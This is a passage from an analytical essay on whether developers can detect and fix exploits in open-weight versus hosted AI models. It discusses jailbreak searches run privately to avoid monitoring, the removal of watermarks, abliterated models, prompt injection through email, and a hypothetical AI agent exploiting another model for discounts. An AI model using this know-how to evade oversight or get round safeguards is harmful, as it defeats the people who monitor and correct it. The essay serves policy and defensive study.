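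The cloud company Cirrascale offers a version in between, a single sealed server with eight graphics chips that can run connected or fully air-gapped. The server holds the model only in memory that empties when the power goes off, and it shuts down if anyone tampers with it, so the customer can't extract the weights. To load a new version of Gemini, the server connects briefly to Google over a private line, Cirrascale's chief executive, Dave Driggers, explained in VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026). For customers who never allow a connection, Cirrascale wipes the old machine and delivers another with the new model. Replacing the server seems workable for a new generation of Gemini, but it is hard to imagine anyone doing it for each new jailbreak.

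Some customers want the power to refuse updates. Google plans to bring Gemini to Google Cloud Dedicated, a service that local partners operate for customers in Europe and elsewhere who worry about foreign control of their systems. 葉 (2026), in *Google 將 Gemini 引進主權雲 斷網仍可獨立運作一年*, reports that the local operator can keep the service running for 12 months without a connection to Google and can block updates in extreme cases. Google has not given a date for Gemini's arrival. The customers' worry is reasonable, since a company that can push repairs into their systems can also push changes they don't want. However, the operator's power to block updates also allows it to block repairs.

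### How an update reaches a phone or laptop

Models on phones and laptops also run on hardware the developer doesn't own, but updates usually reach them automatically. On Android phones, a system service called AICore keeps a shared copy of Gemini Nano, a small version of Gemini, and apps send their requests to the service. When Google publishes a new version, the phone downloads it and AICore switches to it. Chrome manages its own copy of Gemini Nano in a similar way. It downloads a complete new model in the background while the old one keeps working, then switches over. Apple updates its on-device model through the operating system, so delaying a system update also delays any repair to the model.

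These updates only reach a device that goes online, has enough free storage and still receives support from its maker. An unused phone keeps its old weights, but nobody is exploiting them. A user who deliberately keeps a device offline, or copies the model file to another machine where updates can't reach it, is a bigger problem.

Developers can change models on phones much more easily than they can monitor them. Google designed AICore to keep no record of requests or answers after processing them, and this privacy is a large part of the appeal of running a model on a phone. Solaiman and colleagues list being hard to monitor as a risk of powerful on-device models. A developer could replace the weights on millions of phones within weeks but still have to learn of the exploit from a researcher or a complaint. Developers see just as little of what happens on isolated servers, where updates are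 also slow.

### Who is exploiting the model

The value of a fix also depends on whether the person who has to install it wants it. The exploiter can be the user, an outsider attacking someone else's deployment, or another AI system.

A user who wants forbidden help and runs their own copy of a model has no reason to install a fix that would block that help. They also don't need much skill. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who rely on published jailbreaks and ready-made tools, from skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced organizations, who can alter the weights in increasingly demanding ways. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download and run.

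Cost keeps some people from running the largest open-weight models. In early 2025, Solaiman and colleagues estimated that the chips needed to run DeepSeek v3, then one of the strongest such models, cost at least $256,000. Renting chips lowers the initial expense, though, and much smaller models already ran on personal computers. Tse and colleagues conclude that misuse of the largest open models is concentrated among well-resourced groups.

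Many users don't control the copy they are attacking. For example, an employee at a ministry may try to misuse its isolated Gemini model, but the ministry runs the model and presumably wants to stop them, so it would install a fix that the employee would refuse.

When the attacker is an outsider, the deployer and the developer both want the exploit fixed. Suppose a clinic uses an open-weight model to sort its email, and an attacker sends a message with hidden text instructing the model to forward patient records. The clinic is the victim, so it will want to report the attack, if it notices, and install the fix. It still faces the ordinary difficulties of maintaining software, such as hearing that a fix exists and testing it before use. The observe-and-patch reply can hold here even though the developer has no control over the clinic's copy, because the clinic can update the copy itself and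 has reason to do so.

The attacker could also be an AI system. Suppose a company's purchasing agent negotiates with a supplier's sales model and finds that an odd phrase reliably produces a discount. Nobody told the agent to look for a weakness. Like the food company testing recipes, it kept whatever worked. The supplier will want the patch, as the clinic did. But if an AI system exploits its own copy of an open model, the case resembles that of the hostile user, because there is no separate deployer to install a patch.

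This last possibility borders on loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's effective oversight. Tse and colleagues wrote their framework, published in November 2026, for Concordia AI, an AI safety organization, and Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models. They deliberately leave out loss of control because they find no substantial evidence that open-weight release worsens it more than proprietary release does, and they say they will add it if such evidence appears.

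Their choice limits what anyone can conclude from the framework. A lack of evidence that open release makes the risk worse doesn't show that the risk is the same. The framework also describes how an open release removes the developer's ability to monitor a model or roll it back. OpenAI counts both abilities among its defenses against unexpected behavior in its own systems, so if those defenses work, losing them should increase the risk at least somewhat. The framework is much firmer on human misuse, and it treats the developer's loss of visibility as a risk in itself.

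### Counting attacks until the fix arrives

An invented example gives a sense of the scale of these differences. Suppose attackers succeed with an exploit ten times a day for as long as the copies they are attacking remain unfixed. The developer has a fix ready *T* days after the first attack, and the copies then run for another *L* days, on average, before they receive it. The total number of successful attacks is

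*N* = 10 × (*T* + *L*).

| Who runs the copies | *T*: days until the fix is ready | *L*: average further days until it is installed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | 8 | 0 | 80 |
| An isolated customer | 40 | 90 | 1,300 |
| Many willing deployers | 40 | About 86.6 | About 1,266 |
| The attacker | Makes no difference | Never installed | 3,650 in the first year, with no end |

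The average wait of 86.6 days, or 60/ln 2, assumes that half of the remaining copies receive the fix every 60 days. After *t* days, the share still without it is 2^(−*t*/60). If attacks fall evenly on all copies, ten succeed each day when the fix comes out, five after 60 days and two and a half after 120. The area under this curve is 10 × 60/ln 2, or about 866 successful attacks after the fix. Adding the 400 from the 40 days before the fix gives a total of about 1,266. The average wait is longer than the 60 days it takes half the copies to update because a few deployers wait much longer than the rest.

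For the hosted model, the number of attacks depends on how fast the developer notices the exploit and makes the fix, since delivery takes almost no time. Eight days is optimistic but plausible. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o about five days after the flattering update began. Anthropic added a new filter about 18 days after it suspended Fable 5, and 18 days would mean 180 attacks in this example. A developer that suspends the model while working on the fix, as Anthropic did, avoids most of those attacks.

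In the isolated case, the slow installation accounts for 900 of the 1,300 attacks. The example assumes that installation takes 90 days. Google's support policy allows 120 days for a new version, but the contract for customers who run the product themselves allows only 30. A customer who met the 30-day deadline would suffer 700 attacks, and one who took the full 120 days would suffer 1,600. The example also assumes that the customer does nothing before then, although it could shut the service down on the day it noticed the attacks.

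The total for willing deployers is almost the same only because the two average delays happen to be close. The isolated customer's problem ends on day 130, when about 35% of the willing deployers' copies would still be vulnerable. Around 20 of the 1,266 attacks on those copies would come after the first year. The most important assumption here is that everyone updates eventually. If a tenth of the copies were never updated, there would be about 1,486 attacks in the first year and roughly one a day after that.

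Both cases use 40 days for *T*, compared with eight for the hosted model, to allow for the time the developer spends unaware of the exploit. If customers and deployers reported attacks promptly enough for the developer to have a fix ready on day 8, each total would fall by 320, to 980 and about 946, still around 12 times the hosted figure. Halving the time deployers take to update would help more in this example, preventing about 433 attacks.

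None of these improvements affects the attacker's copy. Attacks on it succeed ten times a day whether the developer finds a fix in a week or never finds one, so the total of 3,650 depends only on the attack rate and the length of the year. The attacks might stop because the attacker loses interest, runs out of money or is arrested, but not because of the developer's patch. The hosted model's count of 80 also looks better than it is, because some of the people shut out on day 8 could move to an open model, and the count leaves out whatever they do there.

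The formula assigns the same harm to every success, which suits spam or petty fraud. It works poorly when a single success does most of the damage, such as giving someone usable instructions for a weapon. In that case, the first day matters far more than the next hundred, and even the hosted developer's eight days may be too long.

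## Checking what the developer can learn about attacks on downloaded copies

In the last section's invented example, the developer of a downloaded model took 40 days to learn of an exploit and prepare a fix. That may be optimistic, because nothing alerts the developer when someone attacks a copy on their own computer. The developer may hear about the attack a year later or never, depending on what other evidence exists and whether anyone shares it with them.

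### The missing logs

In the chikungunya case, Anthropic traced a network of accounts from one blocked request. If the same scientists had run an open-weight model on a laboratory server, its developer would have had no prompts, answers or account histories to examine. Tse and colleagues point out that this makes harm harder to remedy as well as to prevent, because the developer can't trace misuse to its source. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes attackers switching off filters and retraining models "under a cloak of secrecy".

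The record of failed attempts may be the most valuable thing the developer loses. A successful jailbreak can look like an ordinary conversation, since it often works by disguising the request. The search for one is easier to spot, because the person sends many versions of the same request and the model refuses most of them.

Suppose a search takes 500 attempts, and each has an independent 1% chance of leading the developer to examine the account. The chance of finishing unnoticed is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. These numbers are invented, and a careful attacker could improve the odds by spreading the attempts over many accounts. But if the attacker runs the search on a private machine, the developer sees none of the attempts.

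### Why private search is cheaper

Private search is also easier. A hosted service can limit how many requests a user sends or ban them. Someone with their own copy pays only for hardware and can run the model day and night. Their copy also stays the same throughout the search, whereas the developer of a hosted model may change it and spoil half-finished work.

An attacker can also learn more from each failed attempt on a downloaded copy. A hosted model usually returns only its answer, so the attacker has to guess why an attempt failed. With the weights, they can inspect the calculations that led to a refusal and see which parts of the input mattered.

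A person who wants forbidden help from their own copy may not need to search for attacks, because they can fine-tune the refusals away. Private search matters more when the target is a copy that someone else runs. If the clinic in the earlier example uses a popular open-weight model without modifying it, an attacker can test attacks on identical weights. Whatever works there will probably work on the clinic's copy, unless the clinic's filters or standing instructions interfere.

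### How findings carry over to hosted models

Attackers may also be able to use open-weight models to find vulnerabilities in similar closed models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts. These vulnerabilities are harder to find by running the closed models alone, because providers monitor and control their use. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), also warned that flaws found in open models can expose flaws in closed ones.

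Developers of hosted models therefore lose some of their ability to detect attacks early. In the example above, an attacker who searched on the hosted model had a 0.7% chance of escaping notice. If the attacker searches privately and then tries only five promising candidates on the hosted model, that chance rises to 0.99^5, or about 95%. The developer still logs those five requests but never sees the hundreds of failed attempts that would have exposed the search.

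This route has limits because an exploit tuned to one set of weights may fail on another, and because hosted models often have filters that a bare copy lacks, so the attacker can't test against the whole system. Publishing the filters removes part of that obstacle. Casper and colleagues note that Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA have released filter models to accompany their open-weight models. These help honest deployers protect their systems, but attackers can also download them and test exploits against them.

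### Logs kept by other hosts

Third-party hosts such as Amazon can keep the logs that the developer lacks. Tse and colleagues expect identity checks and usage monitoring to shift to the platforms that distribute models and the businesses that deploy them. A host that finds a new jailbreak could send it to the developer, who could reproduce it and prepare a fix.

But the host has to keep the logs, examine them and be willing to share what it finds, and it may have promised its customers not to. It may also offer models from many developers and know less about each model than the people who trained it, so it might not recognize that an exploit in its logs is new.

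The share of use that these logs cover is also unclear. Casper and colleagues, Tse and colleagues and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* all discuss the difficulty of monitoring open models, but none of them gives a figure for how much use passes through hosts that keep logs and how much runs privately. The nearest figure is from Casper and colleagues, who report that people were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Download counts don't measure use, because a single download might serve thousands of a host's customers or sit unused on a laptop.

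The split probably varies with model size. Hosts presumably handle much of the use of the largest open-weight models, which are expensive to run, and a smaller share of the use of small ones.

Even an exact figure for total use would be a poor guide to misuse, because people who misuse a model have more reason to avoid hosts. Suppose that 80% of all use but only 20% of misuse passes through hosts that keep logs, and that those hosts detect all 100 cases of misuse on their systems. Someone who assumes that 80% of misuse also passes through these hosts will estimate 125 cases overall, when the true number is 500.

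Developers can also study the misuse of comparable hosted models, as Tse and colleagues suggest, and infer what people are doing with downloaded ones. If scammers are using a hosted chatbot to write fake investment pitches, others are probably using open models for the same purpose. This inference works best for common abuses. It works less well for requests that hosted models reliably block, since the people who make them may have moved to open models for that reason. The developer of an open model can also test known jailbreaks on its own copy. Neither method shows what a model does after someone has altered its weights.

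### Published derivatives

Some people who modify a downloaded model publish their version. The developer can then download that version, test it and sometimes work out how it was changed. Researchers know from such published versions that thousands of text models with deliberately disabled safeguards are in circulation.

Published models can also help explain harm that investigators have already found. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Investigators can examine these images because they circulate, whereas private advice on building a weapon may leave nothing online.

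The number of published models makes them hard to monitor. Casper and colleagues say that platforms such as Hugging Face can struggle to identify and remove models that break their rules. Potentially thousands of new models arrive each day, and with current methods, tracing how the models on a large platform are related would take millions of pairwise comparisons. Tse and colleagues say that derivatives may also lose the original model's terms of use when people re-upload them. Searching these platforms also can't reveal copies that people keep private.

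### Watermarks and fingerprints

Developers can try to mark a model so that they can recognize it or its output later. Some watermarks are added to the text as the model writes, by software that nudges its choice of words toward a hidden statistical pattern that a detector can look for. Someone who runs their own copy can switch this software off.

Other marks are part of the weights. A developer can train a model to give an unusual response to a secret prompt, which acts as a fingerprint. If a website later sells access to an unnamed model, the developer can send it the prompt and check for that response. Another method adds a faint pattern of noise to the weights, which an investigator can detect by examining the file. Researchers can also use statistical tests, which need no planted mark, to judge whether two models were trained independently.

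Ordinary modifications can weaken these signals. Casper and colleagues cite evaluations in which text watermarks became undetectable after people fine-tuned a model, merged it with another, removed some of its weights or stored the weights with less precision. Some marks in the weights survive more of these changes, but they remain vulnerable to distillation, in which someone trains a new model to imitate the old one, and to attacks that combine several modifications.

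False alarms are another difficulty, especially when the marked text is rare. Suppose investigators scan 100,000 suspicious documents, of which a particular model wrote 100. A detector that catches 90% of the model's documents and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 90 of the model's documents and 999 others, so only about 8% of the flagged documents would be the model's.

Even a perfect mark could show only that a scam message came from a certain model, not who wrote the prompt or whether they needed an exploit to get the answer. The secret-prompt method also requires access to the suspect model, which investigators don't have if it runs on a private machine.

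Developers had disclosed little about such methods by late 2025. Casper and colleagues examined the technical reports for ten widely downloaded open-weight models released that year and found no mention of tools for tracing a model's origin or spread for safety purposes. Some developers may have used such tools without saying so. They could have reason to keep a fingerprint secret, since an attacker who knows about it can try to remove it.

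### Incident reports

Databases of AI incidents can alert developers to misuse once it becomes public. One entry, OECD's *Boko Haram Uses AI Chatbots to Enhance Bomb-Making and Attack Tactics* (2026), has a summary that AI generated from news coverage. According to the summary, chatbots directly improved the Nigerian jihadist group's capabilities and enabled more effective attacks.

The study behind the news made more cautious claims. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* explains that the study did not measure exactly how much AI had helped, although former members described stronger explosives and better-coordinated attacks. A developer reading the database entry would learn that there was a problem, but would need the prompts and the model version to reproduce an exploit.

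The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body, already runs a shared database of hashes (short codes calculated from known terrorist files) so that platforms can recognize the same material when someone uploads it again. Heath (2026), in *Closing the Gap*, points out that the database focuses on content and does not cover signs that someone is misusing a model. He proposes a new system through which AI companies, platforms and governments would collect, check and share jailbreak patterns and other signs of misuse.

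A system for sharing information about attacks would help most when one company has seen an attack that others have not. A company that catches a jailbreak on its hosted model could warn the developers of open models with the same weakness. But if the only record of an attack is on the attacker's computer, no company has any information to share.

### Police work and interviews

Investigators sometimes learn about misuse from suspects and their devices. Tech Against Terrorism, which tracks extremist activity online, records public cases in which AI gave operational help in terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. By July 2026 it had recorded more than 30 cases, which involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths, according to the German crime-prevention organization Deutscher Präventionstag (2026).

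That is a minimum count of cases that became public, and the total doesn't show how many involved a downloaded model. The detail available also varies. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, describes a 16-year-old in Finland who used AI to draft a manifesto and prepare for a school stabbing in May 2025. It also mentions a man who was arrested the next month for throwing an explosive device onto subway tracks in New York and claimed he had "used AI" to help make it. A developer can learn very little from a claim like his about what to fix. GNET finds it difficult to determine how much AI contributed in such cases.

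If a suspect used a hosted model, police may be able to ask the company for records even if the suspect has deleted them, but if the suspect ran a private copy, they may have to rely on whatever was saved on the device. In either case, the evidence often becomes available only after an arrest or an attack.

The fullest account of how a terrorist group uses AI came from interviews, not from police files or company logs. Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher who had worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade, conducted 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members. In *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), she says that getting people to talk required a lot of trust-building. The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) dates the interviews to 2025 and 2026.

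Juelich's interviewees said both main jihadist factions had special AI units that put questions to chatbots, advised commanders and managed paid accounts, HSToday reports. They also said foreign operatives had trained selected commanders to write prompts and get around safeguards. One session reportedly brought together 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. This was much more organized than earlier public evidence had suggested. That evidence came mostly from material visible online, such as propaganda, and the prevailing view was that jihadist groups were adopting AI slowly.

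These findings are also a reason not to rely too heavily on hosting to reveal misuse. The tools that former members named were ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Some of the companies behind them also publish weights, but the factions' use of accounts and subscriptions suggests that they relied mainly on online services, whose operators could in principle have seen the requests. Yet former members of one faction described training sessions held between 2023 and 2025, and Juelich's study appeared in July 2026. The companies may have missed the pattern, or noticed parts of it without publishing what they found. The users made detection harder by switching accounts when one was blocked or became risky to use.

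Even so, a company that hosts its model can respond to such a study by searching the records it still has, looking for related accounts and testing its safeguards against the methods the interviewees described. The developer of a downloaded model could run the same tests but would have no records or accounts to check.

Watching extremists' channels can produce earlier and more specific evidence. DW reports that Yuri Neves and Emily Klein, researchers at Moonshot, which works against online threats, saw extremists on messaging channels sharing prompts and links to chatbot conversations. The extremists were also working out together how to get the answers they wanted. A shared prompt gives a developer what it needs to reproduce an exploit, and people can share prompts for open models in the same way. But this method only works if attackers talk to one another where researchers can see them.

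The usual tools of counter-terrorism have a similar limitation. *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot* (Varga, 2026) includes among them intercepted communications, social media monitoring, behavioral assessments and human informants. A person working alone with an offline model sends no messages to intercept, although an informant or a worried relative might still notice something.

### Flaws that outsiders can find

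The developer of an open model can learn from outsiders who study the weights, a source of information that a closed developer largely lacks. Outsiders can look for vulnerabilities, check the developer's claims and attack the model with the same tools that real attackers would use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists this ease of study as a benefit of open-weight models. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-R1, whose release allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier.

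The conditions that help attackers search for flaws in private also help these researchers, who don't have to worry that a company will mistake their tests for an attack and close their accounts. Some of the flaws they find may also exist in similar closed models, so the developers of those models can benefit from the research too. If the developer of an open model wants to keep a flaw quiet, anyone with a copy can confirm it and publish the evidence.

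Outside study can therefore replace some of the information that logs would have provided, since a developer can learn of a flaw and start on a fix without seeing an attack. But the developer still won't know whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, how often, or for what purpose, which makes it harder to decide what to fix first. Tests of the model's behavior have the same limitation. The Inquirer's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* reports that Tech Against Terrorism sent 27 AI models more than 2,300 requests based on real terrorist use, and 32% produced "genuinely usable" information. This test measured what the models will provide, which may differ greatly from what terrorists have obtained.

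Access to the weights also doesn't ensure that a researcher will find a flaw before an attacker does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that wider study makes people more likely to discover harmful flaws but does not guarantee it. Tse and colleagues add that the benefit depends on people having the skills and coordination to act on what they find. Casper and colleagues report that certain major open-weight developers don't consistently promise legal protection to researchers who test their safeguards in good faith, and that some put legal or technical obstacles in the way. The legal terms constrain researchers who want to publish more than attackers, who can work in private and ignore them.

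## Checking whether a fix reaches the copies in use

Suppose an outside researcher finds a flaw in a popular open-weight model, and the developer confirms it and trains a corrected version. If the model were hosted, the repair would be nearly complete. With an open-weight model, the developer can publish the new weights and announce them, but the people using existing copies decide whether to replace them.

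### After the developer publishes a correction

A company that serves the model to thousands of customers may switch to the fixed version within days, and its customers then get the fix without doing anything. A clinic that runs its own copy may reasonably decide to wait, since retraining can change answers unrelated to the flaw. A business that fine-tuned the old weights may put off fine-tuning the new ones. Other people have re-uploaded the old file, often compressed to fit on a laptop, and each of those copies keeps the flaw until its uploader replaces it.

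Tse and colleagues point out that updates to open weights work only if downstream developers adopt them, and they may not. A few base models underlie a large share of applications, so one unrepaired flaw can cause failures in many places at once.

That concentration could also help the developer. The 200 most popular models on Hugging Face (2026) account for 49.6% of all downloads, while about half of the models have fewer than 200 downloads each. Corrected versions of those 200 models could therefore reach many users, if the users chose to adopt them.

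Whether a fix reaches the copies in use also depends on how the developer publishes it. Developers usually release a successor under a new name, so a program written to fetch the old name keeps getting the old weights. A developer could instead replace the files under the old name, and programs that check for changes would download the new ones. But this would not update offline copies or the systems that some deployers tie to one exact version.

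OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which Casper and colleagues use as their example of an irreversible release, shows the size of the task. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a survey of how people use open models, puts its downloads at 37.8 million by May 23, 2026, about nine months after its release. The next most downloaded model of similar size had 6.1 million.

OpenAI has no list of the people who downloaded its gpt-oss models. Some copies may be running on networks it could never contact. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that a government can run these models in isolated classified systems without any relationship with OpenAI. If OpenAI published a corrected version, it could count the new downloads but not the old copies still running.

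### How long old versions stay in use

Lambert and Brand's download totals give some idea of what people do when a model's successor is released. Each monthly average below is a model's total downloads divided by the number of months from its release to May 23, 2026.

| Older version | Total downloads | Average per month | Successor | Total downloads | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
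| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 (December 2023) | 58.7 million | 2.0 million | v0.3 (May 2024) | 31.3 million | 1.3 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 16.5 million | 1.0 million | V3-0324 (March 2025) | 5.2 million | 0.4 million |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 24.8 million | 1.5 million | R1-0528 (May 2025) | 8.8 million | 0.7 million |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct (April 2024) | 42 million | 1.7 million | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (July 2024) | 152.4 million | 6.9 million |

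A newer version can overtake the older one in downloads, but it doesn't always. In the first three rows, the older version has more downloads even after allowing for its head start. The newer Llama model, however, drew about four times as many downloads a month as the one it replaced.

These figures are weak evidence about security fixes. The developers offered the successors mainly as better models, and a warning about a dangerous flaw might have made people switch faster. A lifetime average also includes the surge of downloads at launch, so it can't show how many people still download the old version. Lambert and Brand add that automated tests may inflate the counts by downloading the same model repeatedly, while a copy that a large company downloads once and runs internally for years adds almost nothing to them.

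Data on actual use suggest faster turnover, at least among hosts. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many different models, gave Lambert and Brand data on its ten most-used open models for each month. Meta's Llama models handled 37.4% of the traffic to those models in January 2025 and none by August. Some people were probably still using Llama through OpenRouter, since a model outside the top ten counts as zero, but most had evidently switched within seven months. Switching is easy there because a customer only has to change the model name in a request.

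People who build new models from existing weights moved away from Llama more slowly than customers of the hosting service OpenRouter did. Llama's share of newly published derivatives peaked at 44% in August 2024 and was still 11% in February 2026, long after Llama had dropped out of OpenRouter's top ten. Any flaw in the Llama weights could pass into these new models, whatever Meta had published since.

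### A comparison with ordinary software

Software companies have dealt with slow updates for decades, and their experience suggests what to expect from willing deployers. In 2026 researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Transformers, a free Hugging Face library that many programs use to load models. A malicious model could run code on the victim's machine as soon as the library loaded it, even with the recommended security setting turned on. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Hugging Face Transformers library allowed arbitrary code execution* reports that people downloaded vulnerable versions an estimated 232 million times in the six months before Hugging Face fixed the flaw in version 5.3.0.

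That number measures exposure, not how many installations have upgraded since. It also overstates the number of machines at risk, because the flaw only affected those with a certain extra package. But the library's users had several advantages over people running a flawed model. The flaw had a public reference number, CVE-2026-4372, which security tools can use to find affected versions on a company's machines. New installations would normally get the newest version. And the people who had to upgrade were the ones an attacker would steal from, so they had a strong reason to upgrade.

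A library patch can change only a few lines, so a company can test it fairly quickly, but a retrained model may answer any question differently. I therefore expect deployers to adopt corrected weights more slowly than software patches, although hosts with good automated tests could be an exception.

### What derivatives inherit

A derivative keeps whatever its maker did not change, including flaws that nobody knew about at the time. For instance, DeepSeek trained a smaller model on R1's answers, and that model had 24.7 million downloads by May 2026, almost as many as R1. Correcting R1 does not change the smaller model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) makes the same point about safety tests. A developer tests one set of weights, but nobody has to test the derivatives before people use them, and each modification takes the models in use further from the one that passed.

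A developer has to find the makers of derivatives before it can warn them. Hugging Face lets uploaders tag the model they started from, but the tag is optional. Researchers have not measured how often warnings about flaws reach these makers, but they have measured something similar, how often restrictions on use are passed on. Some developers attach a license that forbids certain uses, such as surveillance or weapons, and expect anyone who publishes a derivative to repeat the terms.

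The terms disappear quickly. *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (2026), an audit of 2,142,823 model pages on Hugging Face, found that evidence of restrictions halves every 1.31 steps of derivation. If a share *s* of models shows such evidence at the start, the share after *n* steps is about

*s* × 2^(−*n*/1.31).

About 59% of the evidence therefore remains after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three. Beyond seven generations, at least 80% of models lack enough public information to determine which restrictions apply.

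*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that only 7% of downloads on Hugging Face go to models that have been through two or more rounds of modification. The loss at the first step, about two-fifths, therefore matters more in practice.

License terms sometimes change between a model and its derivatives. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) describes models released under the MIT license, which allows almost anything, even though their parent models barred commercial use. Model descriptions also get shorter with each generation, and more of them are labeled as software-generated. In *AI Supply Chain Galaxy*, Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) found license risks, conflicts or missing information in 55% of the models they examined. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) traced 232,270 chains from training data through a model to an application. In 39% of them, an upstream component had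 no known license, but the product downstream had a definite one.

License terms and security warnings both depend on someone copying information by hand from one page to the next. License terms are lost often enough to make this a bad way to deliver fixes, though an uploader who is careless about licenses might still pass on an urgent warning.

The audit of restrictions also simulated two remedies. Making each derivative on Hugging Face inherit its parent's terms would need near-complete enforcement to help much, because many parents have no stated terms. Requiring every uploader to declare terms worked with moderate enforcement. The Python Package Index, a repository of software libraries with machine-readable declarations, did not show the same collapse. If uploaders also had to name the parent model, Hugging Face could put a warning on every known descendant of a flawed model, though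 the owners would still have to act on it.

### Attempts to take a model back

If people won't replace a flawed model, the developer can try to remove it from circulation. Several companies have tried to withdraw models, for various reasons.

Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later someone shared the weights as a torrent, which lets users download files directly from one another. Meta responded with takedown requests, including one to GitHub over a program that downloaded the weights. The requests made the files harder to find and put Meta's objection on record, but they couldn't remove the torrent or the copies people already had. That July, Meta released Llama 2 to anyone who accepted its license.

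In August 2024, the company Runway deleted the main Hugging Face page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator it had published nearly two years earlier. Programs with the page's address built in stopped working until their owners changed it. Other users put the same weights on a new page, so the deletion mostly inconvenienced people who relied on the official source.

Platforms can also act on their own. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) reports that Hugging Face removed models related to the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in 2022 and 2023. Staff justified removing one that imitated him singing by citing the license of one of its components, which prohibited political use. A platform can use that justification only if it can still trace the component and its terms, which is another reason the loss of license information matters.

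In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a modified version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai. Its name advertised it as "abliterated for offensive cyber", meaning that its maker had removed its tendency to refuse requests. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found that the same account still offered another abliterated GLM-5.3, which refused only 7.5% of harmful requests in its maker's own tests. A different account had a version "built for offensive cybersecurity", with claims that it had produced working ransomware. In July, the site had hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed.

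Hugging Face did not explain to Stokel-Walker why it removed one model and left the others. Its policy forbids models designed to gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code, but a model without safeguards isn't necessarily designed to do either. The removal took away one download page and perhaps some publicity, but people could still easily download similar models.

Removing a model from one site leaves copies elsewhere, even when the removal is uncontroversial. Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that in November 2026 a security researcher scanned all 3.27 million public models on Hugging Face and found five that carried malware, including a program for taking control of Windows computers. The site disabled them, but people had already downloaded them 2,428 times, and one was still available on Ollama, another service for distributing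 models. Hugging Face had a clear rule, and the downloaders were victims who would gladly have deleted the files.

Takedowns still have some value. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that this is different from making models without safeguards available to everyone. A takedown can stop a casual user who would not look past the first page of results. It also stops new deployers from picking up a flawed version by accident, which may be the main benefit when the flaw is an honest mistake in a popular model.

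*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) explains the limit by comparing weights to encryption software rather than to the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Inspectors can find and count centrifuges, but a file can be in a thousand places an hour after its release. The paper argues that closing access by itself moves the danger to places harder to see and govern. That seems right for people determined to have a model, but less so for those who would have downloaded whatever was easiest to find. Tse and colleagues accept the same limit in their framework. Because a release is irreversible, they recommend responses across the wider ecosystem if a developer later concludes that a released model is too dangerous.

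### Attackers can choose the weakest version

Even if every honest deployer switched to the corrected model, an attacker could keep using the old one. They could pick whichever version ever published gives them the most help for the effort they can put in.

Let *h*(*v*) be the help an attacker can get from version *v* after doing what they can to get around its safeguards. With *n* versions in circulation, the help available to them is

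*H* = max{*h*(*v*₁), *h*(*v*₂), …, *h*(*v*ₙ)}.

Publishing another version can never lower *H*, because *H* is the maximum across all available versions. Suppose the old model's help to attackers rates 60 on some scale. The successor is more capable and would rate 80 without its safeguards, but the safeguards hold it to 20. *H* stays at 60. If someone later defeats the new safeguards, *H* rises to 80. A developer that hosts its models can lower *H*, at least for its own models, by switching off the old version.

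The safer successor still protects the clinic and anyone else who installs it, and it avoids raising *H* by another 20. But it doesn't reduce the danger from the old model.

Optimists can reply that old models soon become too weak to matter. The OpenRouter figures partly support this, since users dropped Llama within months when better models came out. Criminals presumably prefer better tools as well. Tse and colleagues recommend judging a model by what it adds to the tools already available, and by that standard a model from 2023 adds very little today.

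Whether this is reassuring depends on why the old model stopped mattering. If attackers abandoned it for a newer open model whose safeguards they can also defeat, *H* has gone up, and the old model is obsolete only because something more dangerous replaced it. The reply is much stronger when the old model is no longer useful because its targets have improved. Stokel-Walker cites a test by Anthropic in which GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. As people update their browsers, those exploits will work on fewer machines, even though the weights never change.

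Other kinds of harm don't fade. If a model can explain how to make a certain poison, the explanation will be just as good in ten years, and an abusive image of a real person does the same damage whether the software that made it is new or old. Old models can even become more useful. Tse and colleagues point out that search tools can give a model dangerous information it never learned in training, so someone could pair old weights with tools that did not exist when the developer tested the model.

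The reply that older models become obsolete is therefore strongest where defenders keep improving, as with spam and routine hacking, and weakest where the knowledge is fixed and the consequences are severe. The second group includes the help with biological weapons that worries developers most. Once any published model can give that help, releasing a later model that cannot does not reduce the risk.

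### Mortal organisms and durable files

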